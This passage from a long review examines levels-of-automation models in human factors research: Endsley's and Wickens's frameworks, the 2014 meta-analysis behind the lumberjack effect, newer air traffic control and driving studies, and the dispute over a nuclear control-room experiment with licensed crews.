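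Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, divided the main choices into what to automate, how much, and when. She distinguished four grades of granularity, which an improved conflict program that can also carry out manoeuvres would illustrate. Under manual control, the controller would enter every turn. Under programmable control, the controller would set the parameters of a manoeuvre in advance. Under playbook control, the controller would choose from ready-made routines, such as passing one aircraft behind another. Under goal-based control, the controller would state only the separation required. The grades differ in how much work it takes to direct the program, which a level number does not show.

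The display is a separate part of Endsley's model. She wanted it to make the automation's state and limits easy to notice, support the change back to manual control, and let the operator understand what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. One of the critics' main complaints is that two products at the same level can differ on all of these. Her model lets designers describe those differences as part of the display.

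She looked beyond the level because of what she called the automation conundrum. As engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for the US Air Force, quotes her definition of "more automation", which covers more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels and longer sequences of tasks. The level is only one of these four, so a program that does a modest task all day could still make a controller less attentive.

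Some evidence supports treating the level of automation and the share of time spent under it as separate choices. The National Academies committee cited a 2004 experiment in which Kaber and Endsley varied both. The level mainly affected situation awareness, while the time mainly affected workload. A designer who adjusted only the level might therefore improve situation awareness without changing workload much. The committee also found that intermediate levels give people better situation awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

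Jamieson and Skraaning had complained that research on levels reduces design to turning the level up or down and watching the results. That complaint does not apply to Endsley's model, which includes several factors besides level, but these make the model harder to test as a whole. Her talk showed six broad levels, from manual to full autonomy, and combining them with four grades of granularity gives 24 arrangements for a single function, without counting differences in timing or display. Designers can use the model as a list of factors to consider, each with some evidence behind it, but they can't use it to predict what a particular combination will do.

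The National Academies committee made a stronger claim for the defence. It wrote that Kaber and Endsley had refuted the critics, on four grounds:

- Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function.
- They provide a systematic way, linked to cognitive theory, of determining how automation affects situation awareness, workload and performance.
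- They can change during operation, so they do not assume a fixed division of work.
- They concern decisions that designers have to make in any case.

"Refuted" is too strong, and the committee was not neutral, since Endsley chaired it, according to the National Academies list of members. The point about changing levels answers the charge that allocation must be fixed. The claim that levels give "semi-autonomous" a meaning is also fair, but critics who call levels incomplete can accept it. The last point shows that designers must decide who does what, but not that they need a numbered scale to do it. Only the second point bears on whether levels predict performance, and whether it holds depends on the experiments.

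The same chapter also listed a research gap in methods for supporting collaboration between people and AI systems on shared functions. The critics had said that levels leave out something similar.

### Wickens and the degree of automation

Wickens, who had helped write the four-stage model, still treated prediction as central. In his contribution to the exchange, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that both simplifying and elaborating the idea of degree of automation could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Degree of automation combines stages and levels into one ranking, in which later stages and higher levels both count as more automation.

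A system clearly has a higher degree of automation than another if it does everything the other does and more. The conflict program that also recommends a manoeuvre therefore ranks above the one that only warns. But suppose one program predicts conflicts and leaves the response to the controller, while another shows only the raw tracks but automatically transmits the controller's chosen instruction. The first has a higher level of automation in analysis and the second in action, so ranking them requires a rule for how much a later stage counts against a higher level at an earlier one.

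In Kaber's summary, Wickens wanted to both simplify and elaborate the model because people's responses do not change smoothly from level to level. Researchers can merge neighbouring levels if operators respond to them alike, but should keep levels separate where responses change sharply, and find out why. This is a better guide to where detail belongs than a general call for finer levels, but it requires enough data to tell a real jump from noise.

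Wickens's model describes the same kind of trade-off as the lumberjack effect, between routine performance and performance after a failure. Knowing the direction of both effects is not enough to choose a design. In an invented example, the recommending program saves a controller 4 seconds on each conflict when it works and adds 40 seconds when it fails, so it saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one conflict in eleven. But a delay during a failure may end in a collision, so a second lost there matters far more than a second saved on a routine conflict. A designer can use the model to organise this reasoning, but still needs to find the size of each effect and the failure rate, and to judge how bad a failure would be.

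### Levels as a vocabulary

Sheridan, who created the original scale with Verplank, claimed much less for levels than Kaber did. In a remark that Canellas and Haga quote, he said they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He suspected that a science of function allocation for system design might be unachievable, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter "of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", as EE World Online quotes him.

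Sheridan also thought that levels could fail at description. He cited the car categories of the US road safety regulator, which adopted SAE's levels, as a key example of levels that do not suit their context, even for classifying and communicating. Kaber counted that adoption in favour of levels, but Sheridan, who invented the levels-of-automation scale, saw it as misuse. Even levels that are not used for prediction have to draw attention to the differences that matter to the people using them.

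John Lee was somewhat less critical of the car levels. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), a paper on automation in aviation, quotes him as saying that they let engineers from different disciplines discuss the next generation of cars. For design, however, Lee thought several perspectives would be more useful than further refining "who does what". He proposed network analysis, which looks at how the people and machines in an environment depend on each other and compete for resources. For example, two automated cars may try to enter the same gap in traffic, a conflict that neither car's level describes.

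Christopher Miller worried about what is lost when researchers divide a continuous interaction into steps. According to Kaber, Miller accepted that the steps can isolate some causes of human performance but thought they omit details that designers need. Level 6 of the 2000 list, for instance, does not specify whether the time allowed for a veto is five seconds or five minutes. Miller wanted people and machines to share an understanding of the task so that they could negotiate who does it.

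Neelam Naikar objected that levels show who does what at a given time, but a designer also needs to know who *can* do what. She proposed diagrams showing the limits of each person's and machine's abilities and where those abilities overlap. If a controller and a program can both detect conflicts, either can cover for the other, and the organisation can shift the work between them as conditions change.

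Catherine Burns was the most sympathetic of this group. Her commentary, *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2017), agreed with Kaber's article but warned that human factors was falling behind technology. She called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and more field research, and saw an opportunity in the large amounts of data that systems now collect. Kaber credits her with combining degree of automation with cognitive work analysis, a way of studying what a job demands of the people who do it.

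Alex Kirlik thought designers should start from how people adapt to a system, which may differ from what the designers expect. One such adaptation is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. For example, a controller who has learned which warnings usually clear on their own may wait before acting on them. Kirlik wanted interfaces that take advantage of habits like this.

Mary Cummings was the most dismissive of levels. In Kaber's summary, she saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. She preferred to extend an older model by Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes between practised skills, rule-following, and using knowledge to reason through unfamiliar situations. Her version adds expertise and accounts for uncertainty. Designers using it first ask what kind of thinking a function requires, then how much of it to automate. A level doesn't show the kind of thinking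 required, since a thermostat and a system that diagnoses reactor faults could both rank as fully automatic.

These commentators leave levels with a modest role in communication and research. Limiting levels to that role is hard, because officials who write rules tend to use whatever categories exist. Kaliardos, who works at the US Federal Aviation Administration but wrote in a personal capacity, described an advisory committee that drafted recommendations for drones flying beyond their pilots' sight. The committee appeared to want automation levels to determine pilots' qualifications and the equipment aircraft must carry. Kaliardos thought categories could help structure research, but urged caution about basing safety requirements on them. When the agency approves a conventional aircraft, its specialists may examine hundreds of functions, and they do not use automation categories because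 these hide important details.

*Designing by Degree* uses levels as a vocabulary more carefully. It extends an eight-level NASA scale, gives each level a descriptive name, states whether the person is in, on or out of the loop, and maps out the responsibilities. This restores some of what the 2000 list dropped from the original table. Experts compared three ways of dividing work with an uncrewed naval vessel, and judged that a mixture of levels across the stages of a decision best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities. They were judging how realistic the designs were, so the exercise supports levels as a common language among engineers, commanders and policymakers, but it provides no evidence of how well crews would perform.

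### A method for each phase

In his 2019 talk, Kaber suggested that most of these methods compete less than they seem to, because they are useful at different times in a system's life and the output of one can feed into another. "Coactive design" in the table below is Johnson and colleagues' method for working out how people and machines will depend on each other.

| Phase | Methods Kaber suggested | What they are for |
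|---|---|---|
| Concept | The 1999 levels; Burns's work analysis; Cummings's expertise model; Endsley's oversight model; Wickens's degree of automation | Finding feasible divisions of work and projecting their effects, including after failures |
| Detailed design | Kaber's descriptive levels; Cummings's model again; coactive design; Lee's network analysis; degree of automation again | Making the projections more specific and planning how people and machines will coordinate |
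| Development and testing | Coactive design; network analysis; Miller's shared understanding; Naikar's diagrams | Adjusting the design by observing people with prototypes |
| Operation | Miller's and Kirlik's approaches; performance data for the descriptive levels | Seeing how people negotiate tasks and adapt, then updating the models |
| End of life and redesign | Coactive design; network analysis | Using records of actual work to plan the next version |

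Kaber's scheme is a good answer to the objection that levels are incomplete, because it assigns coordination, crew flexibility and adaptation to methods designed for them. But it also leaves levels with a much smaller role. The original levels appear only in the concept phase, and even the descriptive ones mostly serve detailed design. Jamieson and Skraaning had observed that engineers who try to implement a taxonomy may find that "the abstraction does not survive beyond the conceptual design phase". Kaber comes close to agreeing with them about where the original levels stop being useful.

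Using levels in the concept phase does not answer the objection that they predict badly, because the 1999 levels are supposed to help designers predict at that stage how the system will turn out. Kaber wanted designers to use knowledge about people early, so that companies would not have to retrofit a bad design or train operators to put up with it. That is sensible, but a wrong prediction then does more harm, because by the time later tests expose the mistake, if they do, the team has built a prototype around it.

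Dekker and Woods would probably object to the order as well, because the team chooses who does what before it turns to coordination in the next phase. Suppose the team decides that the conflict program will propose manoeuvres and the controller will approve them. The analysis of interdependence may then show that controllers can't judge a proposal without scanning the traffic themselves, so the program saves them little work. Kaber described the process as iterative, so the team could go back and revise its choice. He also had a practical reason for the order. Coactive design needs data on what each person and machine can do and on the planned flow of work, which a team may not have at the start. A rough analysis of interdependence at the concept stage might still catch the worst mistakes.

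The scheme would also be a lot of work. It applies 11 methods a total of 19 times, and Kaber noted that some of them were still under development. He did not report a project that had followed the sequence or explain which steps a small team could skip. Burns's warning that the field is too slow for modern technology applies here too, since a company in a hurry may do only the first step, which is the 1999 levels.

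The example Kaber used to motivate the scheme raises a problem for levels. He divided road hazards into those that early driver-assistance systems can handle, harder ones that a driver can still manage after taking over, and some that neither driver nor car can manage. Engineers work to automate the handling of the middle group, but drivers who rely on the car for easy hazards get less practice, and their ability to handle the harder ones may fade faster than the automation advances. The car could then become less safe in those situations even as its automation improves.

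For this problem Kaber singled out the methods of Burns, Wickens, Kirlik and Lee, and said Lee's could cover constraints that existing level-based approaches do not address. His own descriptive levels, which he did not single out, could record how well drivers take over at a given time, but the danger he described comes from how that ability changes over years of use.

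## Do higher levels predict human performance? The pooled experiments

The best-known prediction about how people perform at different levels of automation is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In a talk for NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) built the argument in steps. The first two, that automation helps and that it can fail, are hard to dispute. The dispute is about what people do when it fails, and whether they do worse the more work the automation had been doing.

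As the degree of automation rises, the effect predicts that:

- routine performance improves, as long as the automation works
- workload falls, also as long as the automation works
- situation awareness gets worse
- performance after a failure gets worse.

The last two predictions are linked, because losing track of the situation is supposed to make people worse at taking over. The fourth prediction of the lumberjack effect is that controllers whose program resolves conflicts by itself will handle a missed conflict worse than controllers whose program only gives warnings. Comparing how controllers do when a program fails with how they do when it works would not test this, because they will obviously do worse when it fails.

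### Endsley and Kiris's navigation task

Endsley and Kiris ran one of the founding experiments in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored specialist knowledge, and compared five levels of automation, from manual control to full automation. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who reads a recommended route may see the same information as someone who plans the route, but processes it less actively.

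This result raised hopes that a middle level would give designers most of the benefit with few drawbacks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the assumption that medium automation was the best choice because it kept the person in the loop "at least to some extent". The lumberjack effect, however, implies that every gain in routine performance comes with a drawback. Single experiments could not settle the matter because they were small, compared different levels, and produced conflicting results.

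### How 18 experiments became one ranking

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

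Onnasch then ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much automation they had, and two of her co-authors checked the ranking. Manual control always got rank 0, and later stages and higher levels both counted as more automation. None of the 18 experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, a pair that would have had no clear order.

The outcomes were harder to combine, because one experiment might measure the time to identify a fault and another the accuracy of a decision. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes. So Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the outcomes too, from worst to best, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

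Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, for each experiment. Tau is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when there is no overall tendency either way. They averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. Each experiment counted equally, regardless of how many people took part.

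Suppose an experiment compares three groups of air traffic controllers, and all the differences in routine performance are significant. After a failure, only the group with the recommending program differs significantly from the others. The manual group has no program that can fail, so it handles the same conflict as it normally would.

| Invented condition | Automation rank | Routine conflicts resolved in time | Rank | Time to resolve the conflict after a failure | Rank |
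|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0 | 70% | 1 | 20 seconds | 2.5 |
| Program warns | 1 | 80% | 2 | 22 seconds | 2.5 |
| Program recommends a manoeuvre | 2 | 90% | 3 | 35 seconds | 1 |

Three conditions make three pairs. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. When no two conditions share an automation rank, tau is (C − D)/√(all pairs × pairs not tied on the outcome). For routine performance, the more automated condition did better in all three pairs, so tau is 3/√(3 × 3), or +1. After a failure, it did worse in two pairs and tied in one, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

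If the last group had taken 300 seconds instead of 35, tau would still be −0.82. The same is true if they had taken 24 seconds, provided the experiment was large enough to make the difference significant. The method therefore shows the direction of an effect but not its size, and a real difference in a small experiment may count as a tie.

Manual conditions cause another problem. If the warning and recommending programs performed identically but both beat manual control, tau for routine performance would be +0.82, even though switching between the programs made no difference.

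Endsley and Kiris's experiment may be a real case of this. The meta-analysis gives it a tau of −0.837 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. Tau takes this value when manual control ranks best, full automation ranks worst, and the three intermediate levels tie. Other patterns of ties can give the same number, but if this was the pattern, designers had no reason from this experiment to prefer one intermediate level to another.

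### What the pooled results support

The table gives the average correlations and the number of experiments whose results went in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The secondary task is an extra task that participants did alongside the main one, which researchers use as another measure of workload.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | Went as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
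| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |
| Routine performance on a secondary task | 8 | +0.29 | 3 |

Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the effect. That is reasonable for routine performance, but it is also the least surprising prediction, since companies rarely build automation that makes ordinary work worse. The prediction about failures has some support. The average was significantly below zero (p = 0.03), but it came from only nine experiments, four of which did not show the predicted decline.

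The workload result is weaker than it looks. Two experiments, one of them Endsley and Kaber's from 1999, found that rated workload rose strongly with more automation. The article gives a one-tailed p of 0.056, just short of significance, but the t value it reports, −1.284 across 12 experiments, corresponds to a p of about 0.11. The result for situation awareness is at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

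The measure of situation awareness was also broad. It included direct questions about the situation and errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had failed to report. Those errors may well come from poor awareness, but they are also failures of performance, so counting them as awareness makes it harder to show that a loss of awareness causes poor performance.

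Better evidence for that link comes from individual experiments. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a thesis that seems to report one of the 18, examined how closely people had monitored each aircraft's details. When the automation was unreliable, people using higher levels took longer to detect a coming collision than people whose automation only gathered information. Awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for this difference, which is the mechanism the lumberjack effect proposes. The result also shows which information controllers were missing, so a designer could put it back on the display.

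In the pooled experiments, a failure meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. Controllers who lose their conflict program know they must search for conflicts themselves, but if the program keeps running and misses one, they may not realise anything is wrong. The nine experiments on breakdowns therefore provide little evidence about how people perform when automation keeps running but makes a mistake, which is probably more dangerous.

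The participants were students in all but four experiments. One of the four recruited Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and the other three tested experts in realistic simulations. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that this changed the pattern, but three experiments could hardly have revealed a difference. Wickens and colleagues later called the lack of real operators in complex settings an "obvious drawback" of the meta-analysis and agreed that Jamieson and Skraaning were right to point it out.

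### The boundary between analysing and deciding

The meta-analysis's most useful claim for designers is that the step from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action matters more than the others. Onnasch and her colleagues looked separately at six experiments that included this step. In these, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They suggested that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better after producing them than after only reading them.

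Onnasch and her colleagues therefore recommended that, if it matters that people can take over after a failure, designers should leave them some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They also rejected the rule that medium levels are best, because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

However, the −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. In one experiment, people managed faults in a simulated process plant by day and again at night after a long time awake. The meta-analysts also looked for the boundary after seeing their main results, so it was a promising hypothesis to test and not yet an established threshold.

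They also looked for other explanations, including display design. They found no effect, but warned that they had too few experiments to conclude that displays don't matter. This evidence therefore doesn't settle the critics' complaint that two products at the same level can differ in safety because of their displays.

### Two newer tests in air traffic control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students on a task close to the conflict-warning example. Half used a program that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other. The other half used one that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both programs handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six.

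Students with the more automated program took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. This figure comes from a comparison across the proposed boundary, and the meta-analysis could not provide one like it. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved, and workload was slightly lower with more automation, a difference that could be due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection, so they tested two of the four predictions and found partial support for one.

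Griffiths and colleagues also found that students did worse when they felt busier than usual. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. They noted that this does not fit the common explanation that operators fail because automation leaves them with too little to do. If a busy controller is more likely to miss a failure, reducing automation to keep the controller involved could sometimes backfire.

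The results of a second simulation published in 2025 go against the lumberjack effect. Its 192 participants used highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and the automation failed only once. The miss rate was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only highlighting than among people who had only automatic resolution. The experimenters suggested that participants had relied on the highlighting to know where to look. When only the automatic resolution failed, people who had both programs noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone.

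The number of failures may explain why the two simulations differ. Students who met six failures had a chance to learn that the highlighting was incomplete, while people who met only one did not. A program that only directs attention can still leave people performing badly when it fails, even though nearly every scale ranks it as less automated than one that acts. Designers should not assume that a product avoids this risk because it analyzes information without making decisions.

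### Partly automated driving

The largest recent pooled analysis, Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), combined 41 driving studies with 1,482 participants. Of these studies, 19 were on real roads and 22 in simulators, and each compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation, which the driver has to supervise. Unlike the 2014 meta-analysis, this one used standardised effect sizes, so it took the size of each difference into account.

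Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload, but drivers using Level 2 were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone.

The workload result counts against a simple prediction that more automation means less mental work, at least for this step. The way workload is measured may partly explain the result. In an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers rated Level 2 as less demanding than manual driving but responded more slowly to a test signal, which researchers normally interpret as a sign of higher workload. The length of the drive may also matter. Saxby and colleagues found no difference in rated workload after drives of 10 or 30 minutes, but lower workload with automation after 50 minutes.

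Another possibility is that supervising the car takes about as much effort as driving it. This would fit Dekker and Woods's argument that automation changes the work. A workload rating alone would not show that change.

The analysis tests only part of the lumberjack effect. It covers a single step on the scale, so it cannot show whether people respond differently at each further level. Vasta and Biondi also excluded studies limited to drivers taking back control, which are the most relevant to failures. More glances away from the road make a loss of awareness plausible, but a driver can look at the road without understanding it, or glance away briefly and still know where the other cars are.

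### Evidence from further afield

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a recent study, addresses part of the prediction. In it, 28 people controlled robots at three levels of autonomy. They rated their workload much lower under full automation than at the two lower levels, which did not differ significantly from each other. This pattern supports Wickens's proposal to merge neighbouring levels when people respond to them alike.

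In *Teaming With Technology* (2025), Jessica Johnson pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved measures of safety and failure handling by about 0.3 standard deviations. She did not rank systems by degree of automation, and her comparison group combined fixed automation with manual control, so her results cannot be used to confirm or refute the lumberjack effect. But they suggest that the timing of changes in level may matter as well as the level itself.

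An experiment with nurses shows that wrong advice can badly harm performance even when the automation has not broken down. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases under four configurations of an AI warning tool, including one with no AI help. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100%. The tool predicted emergencies and left the response to the nurse, so the failure was again on the supposedly safer side of the boundary. However, the experiment compared good and bad predictions and did not test whether a more automated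 tool would have done more harm.

There is even less direct evidence for generative AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that these systems automate all four stages at once, for people without training and on almost any subject. They point out that researchers have established effects like the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working in narrow domains, and they leave open whether the same effects persist, grow or change with generative AI. The students in the 2014 pool had less training than the term "trained operators" suggests, but they had learned the task for the experiment, and none of them used a general-purpose system.

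## Does the pattern hold for professionals? The nuclear control room dispute

Experienced reactor operators and air traffic controllers may notice trouble sooner than students who have just learned a simulated task, but they may also have relied on automation for so long that they cope worse without it. The pooled experiments provide little evidence about which is true, because nearly all their participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning first re-examined the few exceptions and then published an experiment with licensed nuclear operators, which researchers have argued about ever since.

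### Four experiments without students

In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning separately listed the correlations from the four pooled experiments whose participants were not students. In the table, a zero means no significant overall tendency, and a dash means the meta-analysis had no result.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, outside their own field (2009) | −0.82 | – | 0 |
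| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic scheduling task (2007) | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots (2001) | +1 | – | – |

They concluded that there was little evidence for predicting performance, awareness or workload in complex work. That describes the table fairly, but much of the table is blank. Neither military group was doing its usual work, so only two of the 18 experiments pooled in 2014 tested professionals at something close to their own job. Of the experiments with professionals, only the controllers' measured performance after the automation broke down, and its result was zero.

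Endsley criticised Jamieson and Skraaning at length in 2024 and argued that the zeros hide trends. The six participants in the routing experiment tended to be slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). In the scheduling experiment, which had three people per condition, performance was worse under high automation (p = 0.07). Twenty controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable conflict detection aid (p = 0.14), even though the unreliable condition always came last, when they had the most practice.

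All three trends are in the direction the lumberjack effect implies. None is strong evidence, and Endsley described both military groups as inexperienced, so their results tell us little about professionals either way. Her account of the controllers' experiment also doesn't match the table. She reported that the aid clearly improved performance in normal conditions (p = 0.01) and that nobody measured situation awareness, but the table lists a zero for both. The zero for awareness may come from the meta-analysis's broad definition of the term. With so few experiments, choices about how to code each one matter a lot.

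### The stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole plant. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, appeared online in 2019 and in print a year later, but they had dated the experiment to 2002 in their 2018 presentation. Its original purpose was not to test the lumberjack effect.

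Eight crews of three worked with a computer system that helps operators follow written procedures. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, one of them manual, with a different variant of the scenario each time. A pressure relief valve stuck open in every variant, and the scenario had three phases:

1. For about 30 minutes the crew tested the relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open. This gave the crew a chance to see the fault and to deal with it by closing a linked block valve.
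2. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

The procedure system could not continue by itself while the valve was open, because the conditions for moving to the next step were not met.

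Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect implies. They found no effect on workload or on how quickly and well crews handled the fault. But operators reported that at higher degrees of automation, they found it harder to cooperate with the automation and stay in the loop.

These complaints were statistically stronger than the gain in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning reported that automation explained 30% of the variation in awareness scores, but that figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The figure is about 11% when calculated from their general test for any difference among the four degrees (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). Calculated the same way, it is 41% for cooperation and 20% for out-of-the-loop problems.

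Judging by the 63 in that test, the analysis also seems to have treated about 22 operators as separate cases, although they worked in eight crews. People who have just handled a fault together tend to give similar answers, and ignoring this can make an effect look more certain than it is. The same caution applies to both the complaints and the awareness scores.

### Three other simulator studies

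Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed three other simulator studies alongside this one. None of them showed the lumberjack effect, but they were not well suited to finding it.

Automated procedures made routine work more efficient in an earlier experiment at a simulator of the French utility EDF. The degree of automation had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The reported statistics fit a group of six people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. Each worked alone, and using the procedure system was optional.

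In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers expected crews to fall out of the loop. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have done so, and the researchers also searched awareness scores, performance, video and interviews for signs of this. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew had stayed in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm was absent. The study seems to have had no condition with less automation, so it can't show whether less automation would have been better or worse.

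The third study was the 1998 experiment whose scenarios could be scored at almost any level of automation, depending on the formula. Its designers deliberately let the level and the scenario vary together because they believed the two can't be separated in real work. They chose realistic scenarios that experts rated high or low on automation and on complexity, then adjusted them to fit. If crews did worse in the highly automated scenarios, nobody could tell whether the automation or the scenario was the cause. The valve experiment is the better test because it largely avoided this problem by changing the procedure system while keeping much the same fault.

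### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues objected that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation, but here the valve failed while the procedure system worked as designed. A system that helps people manage faults might well make them better at it as long as the system keeps working. Wickens and colleagues wanted a test in which the procedure system disappeared or suggested wrong steps.

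Jamieson and Skraaning themselves classified the result in two ways. In 2018, their table listed the experiment's performance score under routine performance and left the failure column empty. In the 2020 article, they analysed failure performance and said they had no measure of routine performance. The change shows how easily handling a stuck valve can be classified as either routine or failure performance.

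Their longer answer, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, divides automation failures into three main kinds. In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself breaks or loses power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but depends on something that doesn't, such as a faulty sensor. In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads people, for example by hiding which mode the automation is in. On this view, a stuck valve that stops a procedure is a failure of the automated system as a whole.

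Endsley supported Wickens's other four objections but rejected this one. She agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to go further and study failures within whole systems of people and machines.

The broader definition is closer to what operators face. If a conflict-warning program stops because it has lost its radar feed, the controller loses the program's help even though the software is sound. But Wickens's objection still limits what the experiment can show. A procedure that halts gives the crew a reason to look for the cause. If the system had wrongly marked the valve as closed and moved on, a crew relying on it to check the valve would have had no such prompt. Jamieson and Skraaning tested a fault that blocks the automation, so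 their result may not apply when the automation makes an error and continues.

### What the awareness questionnaire measured

The rise in situation awareness is the experiment's only result that actively contradicts the lumberjack effect, and it depends on an unfamiliar questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important eight process parameters (readings such as temperature or pressure) had been. The researchers then scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with the judgment of plant experts.

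Wickens and colleagues pointed out that knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that people answered after the event, when they might already have worked out what had happened, and that no published study had validated the questionnaire.

General knowledge of the plant would not make scores rise with automation, because the same crews worked at all four degrees and whatever they already knew would have helped them equally at each one. It could, however, make differences between the scores harder to detect. The timing is a more serious problem. A more automated procedure might have helped crews understand the fault by the end without helping them follow it as it developed. A controller who understands a near miss afterwards may still have noticed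 it too late.

In their 2024 reply, Jamieson and Skraaning said that no awareness measure has been validated enough for process control, and that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions can disrupt the work. They had developed the questionnaire to succeed a method that tracked where operators looked, because it took fewer resources. In two studies, scores from the eye-tracking method had correlated moderately with an established awareness test. That correlation supports the eye-tracking method, but the questionnaire would need a similar comparison. Readers can at least inspect the study's scales and instruments, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) posted online in *Absence_of_DOA_effects_Supplement_Scales_and_Instruments-revised*.

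Jamieson and Skraaning had a stronger case when they accused their critics of a double standard. The critics who wrote the meta-analysis had accepted indirect signs of awareness, including errors, so they could hardly dismiss a questionnaire for being indirect. Jamieson and Skraaning also correctly rejected Endsley's argument that the result was doubtful because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. When the same people take part in every condition, overlapping intervals do not show that a difference is unreliable.

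The critics thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' complaints too readily. Wickens and colleagues noted that the questions that drew these complaints came closest to the problem under study. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, argued that experts know their own limits and may sense, before their performance shows it, that an unexpected event would overwhelm them. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the complaints might reflect unfamiliar equipment, a dislike of automation or the experimenters' influence. They added that the lumberjack effect is not a claim about how people feel.

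Research on drivers gives some support to this caution. According to Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, people using automated driving in a simulator overestimated their awareness and readiness and recognised hazards more slowly. If the nuclear operators misjudged themselves, they erred in the opposite direction. Self-reports may therefore be a poor measure of performance, but designers should still want to know why licensed operators found a system harder to work with as it became more automated.

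### Eight crews and a fault they had seen before

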